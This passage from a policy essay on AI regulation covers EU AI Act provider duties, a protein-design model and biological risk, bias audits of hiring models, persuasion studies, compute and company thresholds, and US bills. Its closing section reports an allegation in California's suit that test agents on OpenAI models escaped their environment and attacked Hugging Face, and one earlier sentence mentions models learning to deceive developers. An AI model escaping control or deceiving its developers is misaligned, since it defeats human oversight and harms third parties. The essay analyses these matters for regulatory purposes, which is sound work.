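A provider that properly excludes hiring may pass the duties to its customers. Under Article 25, a company takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. An employer who pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot whose maker has clearly ruled out hiring seems to have changed the chatbot's purpose. Like the recruitment agency that built a job-ad tool on a general ad system, the employer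 would then have a provider's duties for software it could not inspect. If the maker had allowed hiring, the maker would have been the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer would have had only a deployer's lighter duties.

This result is sensible for a software company that builds a recruitment product on someone else's model, because the company chose that business and can test what it sells. It is harsh on a shop manager who ranks CVs with a chatbot on a phone, and an authority would seldom find out about such use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle whether typing a request into a chatbot is enough to change the chatbot's purpose.

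AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, raise the question of what counts as one system. An employer might have one agent collect applications, another summarise them, a third score the summaries and a fourth write the rejections. Collecting and summarising each look like clerical work. But the draft's rule on linked systems, which stopped the ad platform from separating its click predictor from its auction, would also make these agents a single high-risk system if someone had configured them for recruitment and their scores influenced who got an interview. The rule is less clear for a general agent that someone simply tells to fill a vacancy and that picks its own tools, because nobody has configured it for a listed use before the request arrives.

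### A protein model outside the rules

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's chain of amino acids, its three-dimensional shape or the function it should have, and the model fills in the rest, much as a language model completes a sentence. This can speed up work on vaccines and treatments, but Qureshi and Griffith's team fear that it could help someone design a pathogen.

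They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They reason that small gains multiply. If the chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances of completing each step, doubling four of them makes success 16 times as likely.

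A tiny probability may still be tiny after a sixteenfold increase. The researchers also based their ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without laboratory tests. They acknowledge that the chain simplifies obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much risk. ESM3 is therefore better evidence of how far the EU's rules reach than of how dangerous protein models are.

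The rules seem not to cover ESM3. It does not generate human language, so under the Commission's guidelines it is not a general-purpose model, and only a general-purpose model can pose "systemic risk" in the legal sense. The guidelines give models trained to simulate physical systems as an example of what they exclude. But parts of the Act suggest that models like ESM3 should be covered. Lawmakers named easier access to biological weapons among the risks they had in mind, and listed biological sequences among the kinds of data the Commission may consider when it designates a model.

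Qureshi and colleagues report that training the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, which would put it well above the first threshold. That appears to be a mistake, because EvolutionaryScale, the company that developed ESM3, reported the figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. By that rule, training the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, on one pass through 771 billion units would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, or a fifteenth of the threshold. Anyone can download this version, while the larger ones are available only through the company's own service, which filters requests for safety.

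The researchers want the Commission to designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk and to relax the language requirement in its guidelines. If the smallest version also falls below 10²³ operations, relaxing that requirement would not cover it unless the computing test changed too. They also propose letting the Commission designate any model with dangerous capabilities, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would cover the smallest version more directly, but it needs new legislation. They also suggest adding such models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

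The other tests do no better. Annex III does not list protein design, so ESM3's stated purpose would not make it high-risk, and a regulator who waited for measured harm would have none on which to base a tier.

### Audits of language models in hiring

The ad researchers learned most by changing one detail and comparing the results. The same method works on a language model used to judge job applicants, and outsiders can apply the method without the developer's help.

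An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, gave five models about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly varied names and experience. Among candidates with similar records, the models scored women higher and Black men lower. The researchers estimated that this would shift a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. This effect is far smaller than the skew in the Facebook job ads, but an employer who used such a model for every vacancy would apply the same bias to every applicant.

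In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi took 332,044 real job ads from an Indian government website and asked several open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for each. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, and women did worse in occupations where men predominate. But one model chose the woman for 1.4 per cent of the ads and another for 87.3 per cent. The design probably exaggerates the bias that would appear in real hiring, since few recruiters ask a model to choose between two people who differ only in sex. Still, the variation shows that a regulator could not test one language model and apply the result to the rest.

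A regulator also cannot measure bias in one setting and apply the result to others. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started from simple tests in which an instruction not to discriminate had been enough to remove bias. They then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The direction for Black men is the opposite of what An and her colleagues found. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 per cent by editing the model's internal representations of race and sex, which an outside auditor could do only with an open model.

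Job advice gives an even sharper contrast. For *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova and colleagues told models that they were talking to a man or to a woman. This made a negligible difference to the models' scores on examination questions but a large difference to their advice on salary negotiations. In one example, a model suggested that a woman ask for $280,000 and that a man with the same background ask for $400,000. A developer who ran only the examination test could have honestly reported finding no bias.

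As far as anyone knows, none of these developers meant their models to treat applicants differently, and the ad platform's engineers didn't mean to hide lumber jobs from women. All these models are now more than a year old, so the figures don't describe today's products. Like the ad experiments, the studies measured what the software recommended without tracking who was hired. They also did not compare the models with the human recruiters they might replace.

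### The same skill with different effects

The effect of a single ability, such as persuasion, can vary widely. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. If regulators set tiers by capability, this result would count heavily.

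*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested a use that many people fear. It gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

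The two studies are compatible. A chatbot can be very persuasive and still change few minds if the subject seldom comes up or if it has to hide what it is doing. A tier based on capability would treat the open and hidden chatbots alike, although the open one had 21 times as much effect per person. A tier based on purpose might place the hidden one higher because of the deception, even though its effect was smaller.

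A small effect on each person can still add up to a large total. Shifting ten million users by one point produces as much total movement as shifting just under half a million by 21 points. A company whose popular assistant has a weak influence on each user could therefore contribute more to a change in public opinion than a campaign group that strongly influences fewer people. This supports the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest duties depend on how many people a platform reaches.

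### Where the comparison with ads breaks down

Researchers studying ad delivery could measure a single outcome, the share of each group among an ad's viewers. A general-purpose model has no single outcome to measure. Its users may lose pay through bad negotiating advice, ship software with a security flaw or get a wrong answer about a medicine. The company's records end with the conversation, so it does not know whether the woman who was told "$280,000" asked for that amount. Even with perfect records, adding up harms as different as lost pay and a missed diagnosis would require a common scale, and regulators have not agreed on one.

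Measuring a model's causal contribution is much more promising for one use at a time. The maker of a CV-ranking tool built on a language model could randomly switch off the ranking for a small share of vacancies and compare who gets interviews. That would show the tool's contribution at those employers, but not the same model's contribution when it drafts contracts.

Rare, severe harms are a harder problem, because nobody can wait for them to happen. Suppose that in one of every billion conversations, a model gives someone the help that makes a serious attack possible. An auditor who ran a million test conversations would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing this. If customers held a billion conversations a day, it would happen about once a day. The auditor could improve the odds by asking the model directly for dangerous help, but that would test what the model can do rather than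 how often it does harm.

Developers can measure how much a model contributes to a proxy for harm. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial in which 50 biologists and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The result doesn't show how much current models, which are far stronger, would help. Developers can still reuse the design because it includes a baseline and measures the effect before anyone is hurt.

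Answering questions is very different from making a weapon, however. Seeing a job ad is also very different from getting a job, but researchers could in principle have tracked whether the people who saw the ads were hired. For biological weapons, a regulator has to decide how much help with a stand-in task justifies strict duties without ever learning how well the task predicts the harm.

### Regulating the use, the model or the company

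Some people conclude from this that the law should regulate only what people do with models. The persuasion trials support this view, since the effect depended so much on how people used the models. Rules on use also let developers experiment without asking permission, and they impose duties where a mistake would hurt someone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulating by use is the wrong approach for the most advanced models. Some dangers arise in training, for example if a model learns to deceive its developers, and the people who later use the model cannot see or fix the problem. Lawmakers would also have to foresee the technology's important uses while people are still discovering them.

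They think rules on use can be costly as well, and their main example is a job ad. Texas legislators considered a bill in 2025, HB 1709, that would have required plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to employment. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that posts a vacancy on social media. The platform's software decides who sees it, so the business might have to write an assessment of an algorithm it knows nothing about. They class this among millions of benign uses. (By their own account the bill exempted small businesses as users, so a larger employer would fit the example better.)

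The experiments on Facebook make that use look less benign, since some job ads reached audiences that were more than 90 per cent one sex. But Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that the employer is the wrong party to assess it, because the employer can't see or change the predictions. The platform can, and a rule that required it to do the assessment would avoid most of their objection.

They are equally critical of rules that start from the model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better by working through a problem before answering, and o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Training o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that a vetoed California bill had used as its threshold. Caputo (2025) raises a related concern that rules based on the scale of pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage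 of training, become less effective if developers stop relying on it.

A compute threshold can also cover too many models. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who had joined the Trump administration as its AI adviser in 2025, objected to a draft bill that would classify models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies each year.

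Even counting the operations involves choices. A developer may restart a failed training run or use one model to write training data for another, and a regulator has to decide whether that computing counts. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case, a large, regulated model helps to discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a small model below the threshold. The regulator would have to decide whether the small model should count because the large one helped to cause it, which is the kind of question the threshold was meant to avoid. If human researchers also contributed, the regulator would have to weigh their part against the model's.

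Regulators could instead list dangerous abilities, such as deception. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to recognise these abilities, and that such a rule would reward developers for not looking for them. An effects test would also reward not looking, because a platform that doesn't measure skew in its outcomes cannot be moved up a tier.

They propose regulating the company. For example, the duties could apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Spending changes more slowly than technology, legislators can understand it, and a company cannot lower it by avoiding a safety test. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm, rather than to drug makers, whose pills do not change after leaving the factory. A regulated developer might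 report at fixed intervals on any new capabilities it had found, so nobody would have to decide whether nightly retraining had produced a new model.

Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts already have ways of treating related firms as one. A more serious weakness, which Ball and Ramakrishnan concede, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the leaders. For example, a $1 billion threshold would have left out EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, which started in 2024 with about $142 million from investors. Ball and Ramakrishnan also say they are not trying to regulate software built for one task, such as processing insurance claims. A company rule would therefore supplement tiers for CV screeners and ad systems, and could not replace them.

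### Bills in Congress

American legislators mostly combine criteria for the model with criteria for the company that develops it. California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a 2026 federal draft would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue.

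The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same federal effort. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, under which a developer's duties would depend on its size, and lawmakers hoped to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the new version with two other proposals as of 4 December:

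| Proposal | Before a model's release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs government approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The model must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |

None of the three proposals is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the duties depend on how advanced a model is, regardless of what its customers use it for, so none would address a skewed job ad.

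The SAFE AI Act would add a rule based on effects by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Advance duties would thus depend on a model's capability, and payment for damage would depend on what the model had actually done. This division is reasonable because a court can examine a specific event after it happens, whereas a tier is assigned beforehand. The bill would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its three sponsors, argues that safety should not depend on a company's promise (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

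### California's suit against OpenAI

California is already trying to hold a developer responsible for a model's effects under laws not written for AI. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. It alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

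The state mainly argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were skilled at hacking and behaved unpredictably, left out safeguards that it builds into its public products, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

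A test of intended purpose would have barely applied to these models. OpenAI was evaluating them and had not sold them to anyone, and the EU's AI Act generally exempts testing done before a system goes on the market. A rule requiring approval before release, like the one in the MONITOR Act, would also have taken effect too late.

Causation is easier to establish for the company than for the software. Hundreds of agents took part, so the attack would probably have gone ahead if any one of them had been absent, and a but-for test applied to each agent would clear them all. Under the same test, OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation in that environment was a cause, because there would have been no attack without the evaluation. The test gives no such clear result for the ad auction, where part of the skew came from rival advertisers whom the platform did not control.

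Even a successful suit would come months or years after the damage. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to preventing such an attack, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. But an evaluation like the one in July might happen even before those tests, while the company was finding out what its model could do. Most of the bill's measures also wouldn't start until 18 months after it became law.
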